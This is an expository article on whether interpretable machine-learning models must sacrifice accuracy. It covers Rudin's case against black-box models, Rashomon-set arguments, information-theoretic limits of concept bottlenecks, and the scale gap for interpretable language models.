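Monet loses about a point of accuracy by using readable experts, and weight-sparse transformers need at least a hundred times as much computation as dense ones. ProtoPNet was more accurate than an ordinary network with some backbones and less accurate with others. Researchers disagree about whether such results reflect a general rule. Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) is the best-known argument that they don't.

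### Rudin's case

Rudin argues that courts and hospitals should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards, and calls it a "myth" that this must reduce accuracy. Rudin criticises a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA that shows accuracy falling as explainability rises, but has no data behind it and no units on its axes. Rudin also objects to comparing CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep network from 2018 and attributing the difference in accuracy to interpretability.

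The main example is COMPAS, a formula for predicting reoffending that takes more than 130 inputs. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules was about as accurate. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Using fewer inputs also reduces clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

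Interpretability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin's team predicted electrical failures in New York City, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more by reading the models, finding faults in the data and processing it again.

Rudin admits that interpretable models take more computing and more expert time. She suggests a possible rule that would bar anyone from using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. Both rules allow for cases where interpretable models are less accurate.

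In their 2021 paper, Rudin and colleagues claim that there is "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff", although they concede that making a model very sparse almost always reduces its accuracy. They extend the claim to computer vision, citing ProtoPNet and Koh and colleagues' concept bottlenecks. The claim is too strong for images, because ProtoPNet lost up to 3.5 points of accuracy against its matched baselines and the bottlenecks lost at least 2.4 points on birds.

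### Many good models, some of them simple

The theoretical argument starts from the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many datasets similarly allow many different models that predict about equally well. For a family of models F, the Rashomon set is

{f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model in the family and θ is a tolerance, such as one percentage point.

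Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, give an example with 100,000 models, of which 1% are good. If 526 of the models were simple, and these were a random sample, the chance that at least one was good would be about 99.5% (1 − 0.99⁵²⁶). If only 0.1% of all the models were good, a similar chance would require 5,156 simple models.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gives a more realistic argument, which does not treat simple models as a random sample. It assumes that every complex model has a simple one within some small distance δ that makes nearly the same predictions. Any ball of radius δ that fits inside the region of good models must then contain a simple model. A large region has room for many separate balls, so it contains many simple models. The assumption is plausible for decision trees, since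 a shallow tree can often approximate a deeper one.

One sign of a large Rashomon set is that very different algorithms score alike. The 2024 paper shows this with records from the credit-scoring company FICO, where the task is to predict who will default on a loan:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
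| Two-layer additive risk model, interpretable | 73.8% |

The margins are about two points in either direction. A single decision tree with seven leaves also reached about 72% accuracy. FICO had released the data for a contest to explain opaque models, and the organisers believed that no accurate interpretable model existed.

Noise helps to explain why this happens so often. Noise here means that identical inputs can have different outcomes, as when two people with the same credit record differ in whether they repay. Suppose two classifiers are wrong 5% and 10% of the time, and a fifth of the labels are flipped at random. Their error rates become 23% and 26%, so the gap shrinks from five points to three. The measured error rates also become less certain. With 1,000 test cases, the standard error of the better classifier's error rate rises from 0.7 to 1.3 points.

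In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) describe how noise makes overfitting more likely, which analysts notice on held-out data and respond to by switching to a simpler family of models. A larger share of the models in that family are good, which the researchers confirmed on 19 datasets. Their evidence concerns tabular data, where each column, such as age or number of past arrests, is meaningful on its own.

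### What the argument leaves open for images and language

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restricts the argument to noisy outcomes. The argument excludes photographs, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Rudin puts language in the same category as photographs and accepts that very complex networks dominate both fields.

Language does not fit this division well. Many words can follow the same context, so predicting the next word is noisy by Rudin's definition, yet large networks are far better at it than small models. Noise alone is evidently not enough for a simple model to match a complex one. The argument also requires that some simple model closely approximate each complex one, and no short decision tree closely approximates a transformer.

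This doesn't prove that readable networks must be worse at images or language. There may be many equally good networks of the same size, some easier to read than others. Donnelly and colleagues relied on this possibility when they searched ProtoPNet's equally good last layers for one without the bad prototypes. But a readable network's accuracy still has to be measured, because the Rashomon argument can't guarantee it.

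### Replies from those who expect a cost

Breiman believed that accuracy generally required complexity, and graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction. Rudin replies that Breiman was grading only CART, which chooses one split at a time and never corrects a bad one. On a standard test problem in the 2021 paper, CART's tree had 16 leaves and scored 69%, while an optimised tree with nine leaves scored 73%.

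Other researchers still assume the trade-off exists with real data. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) considers methods that explain a prediction by selecting a few input features, and expects fewer features to mean lower accuracy. In its experiments on real data, the paper accepts the most interpretable solution within 5% of the full model's accuracy. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which random forests beat the main transparent method by less than 5% on average. It also cites a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off.

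Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how people who expect inspectable designs to lose accuracy and people who don't can both be right. They treat interpretability as a restriction to a smaller family of models. The best model in the smaller family can't be more accurate than the best in the larger one, but it may be easier to find from limited data.

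An interpretable model can be more accurate than an ordinary one when training data is scarce, even if its lowest achievable error is higher. Suppose the lowest achievable error is 5% for an ordinary model and 7% for an interpretable one. With little data, training might leave them 6 and 2 points above those minimums, so the interpretable model has the lower error, at 9% compared with 11%. With plenty of data, both might be only 0.1 points above, so the ordinary model has the lower error, at 5.1% compared with 7.1%. This pattern fits the results for DeepProbLog, whose written rule helped most when examples were scarce. Language models train on trillions of words, so they probably have less to gain from this effect.

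A readable model can also exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. No known algorithm learns such rules efficiently in every case. Learning becomes efficient if the algorithm may instead return one long list of conditions over (2n)³ new variables, where n is the number of original ones. With 100 original variables, there are eight million new ones, and few people would call the result readable.

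### The price of a strict bottleneck

For a concept bottleneck, information theory gives the exact cost of leaving something out. Let X be the input, C the concepts that the network computes from it, and Y the answer. If the final map gives each answer the probability q(Y|C), its average log loss is

E[−log q(Y|C)] = H(Y|C) + E[KL(p(Y|C) ‖ q(Y|C))]

H(Y|C) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the concepts are known. The KL term measures how far the map's probabilities are from the true ones, p. It is zero when the two match and positive otherwise, so the lowest achievable loss is H(Y|C). By the same reasoning, a model that uses the whole input can reach a loss of H(Y|X).

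Since the network computes C from X, anyone who knows X learns nothing more from C, and H(Y|X) = H(Y|X,C). The rise in the best achievable loss is therefore

H(Y|C) − H(Y|X) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C) = I(X;Y|C)

This is the information about the answer that the input contains and the concepts omit.

Suppose a bird counts as a cardinal if it has both red plumage and a crest. Half the birds are red, half have crests, and the two properties are independent. A photograph shows both, so H(Y|X) = 0. If the list of concepts leaves out "crest", a bird that isn't red is still certainly not a cardinal, but a red bird has a 50% chance of being one, which is one bit of uncertainty. Since half the birds are red, the missing concept adds an average of half a bit of uncertainty per bird, and accuracy can't exceed 75%.

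The amount of information lost depends on how well the remaining concepts predict the missing one. If 90% of red birds have crests, the loss falls to 0.23 bits and the limit on accuracy rises to 95%. A model that exceeds this limit must be getting information some other way, such as through concept leakage.

A model with a complete list of concepts can still lose accuracy if its final map is a weighted sum, which can't express the rule "one or the other but not both". If the two concepts are independent and each is present in half the cases, the model's best option is to assign every case a probability of one half. The loss is then one bit, all of it from the KL term.

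### What a residual channel buys

A residual channel Z reduces the lost information to I(X;Y|C,Z). If Z records whether the bird has a crest, no information is lost and the model can be right every time, but the concepts then explain less of the answer. Before anyone looks at a bird, there are 0.81 bits of uncertainty about whether it is a cardinal. Red plumage supplies 0.31 bits and the residual supplies the other 0.50, so the named concept accounts for 38% of the information.

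The formula doesn't limit Z to the crest, so Z could carry the finished answer, and the model could ignore the plumage and be just as accurate. Debot and Marra therefore distinguish two kinds of interpretability. A model is functionally interpretable if people can follow the final map, and representation-interpretable if the prediction uses only readable quantities. A weighted sum that copies the answer from one unlabelled number is functionally interpretable, but following it doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

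The test counts how often predictions stay the same with the residual cut off, and its score can also mislead. In the bird example, a model that uses both the plumage and the residual keeps 75% of its answers. A model that ignores the plumage and answers "no" whenever the residual is cut off also keeps 75%, because three quarters of the birds are not cardinals. The score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for a constant guess.

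PRISM and Steerling-8B lose no information to their inspectable parts, because their residuals restore the whole hidden state before the last layer. Any accuracy they lose must come from training, where extra loss terms conflict with the prediction objective.

### How comparisons mislead

Whether an inspectable design loses accuracy can depend on the backbone, as it did for ProtoPNet, so a test with only one backbone could show either a loss or no loss. Comparing an ensemble of inspectable networks with a single ordinary network is also misleading.

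Unequal tuning is harder to spot. Rudin recalls years of papers that reported tiny improvements, some of which came from slightly different preprocessing or from repeating the experiment until it gave the desired result. If a method's accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across runs, the best of five runs will be about 1.2 points above its average, which is half of what the jointly trained bottleneck lost on birds.

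Easy benchmarks hide differences in accuracy between models. Rudin and colleagues (2021) mention a fertility treatment model whose reported AUC was inflated by many obvious cases. Suppose two models have AUCs of 0.60 and 0.70 on the hard cases. If the number of negative cases is doubled by adding ones so obvious that both models always rank them below every positive case, the AUCs rise to 0.80 and 0.85, and the gap between them halves. CLEVR has a similar problem now that several designs score about 99% on it.

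An average can hide a large loss on one task. A model that loses 20 points on one test out of ten and nothing on the others loses only two points on average, but someone who needs that one task still faces the 20-point loss. A single test can also make a model's average misleadingly high, as a mathematics test did for Steerling-8B.

### The gap in scale

Steerling-8B has eight billion parameters, the largest Monet has 4.1 billion and the largest PRISM has 1.6 billion. Weight-sparse transformers have at most tens of millions of nonzero weights. For comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2 had about a trillion parameters in 2025, 125 times as many as Steerling-8B, though it used only 32 billion of them for each token. The companies behind the strongest closed models mostly keep their sizes secret.

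Making up for even a small drop in accuracy could take much more computing at that scale. In Madsen and colleagues' fit for ordinary left-to-right models, loss is proportional to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.06. Offsetting a 1% higher loss would take about 18% more computing, and offsetting a 5% higher loss would take more than twice the computing. Their fit comes from much smaller models, so these figures are only a rough guide.

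Gao and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey of intrinsically interpretable language models that interpretability and performance "need not be mutually exclusive". They add that researchers have tested most of these designs only at small or moderate scale, and that larger versions may need more memory and be less stable to train. They also say it is still an open question when a readable structure helps learning and when it hinders it.
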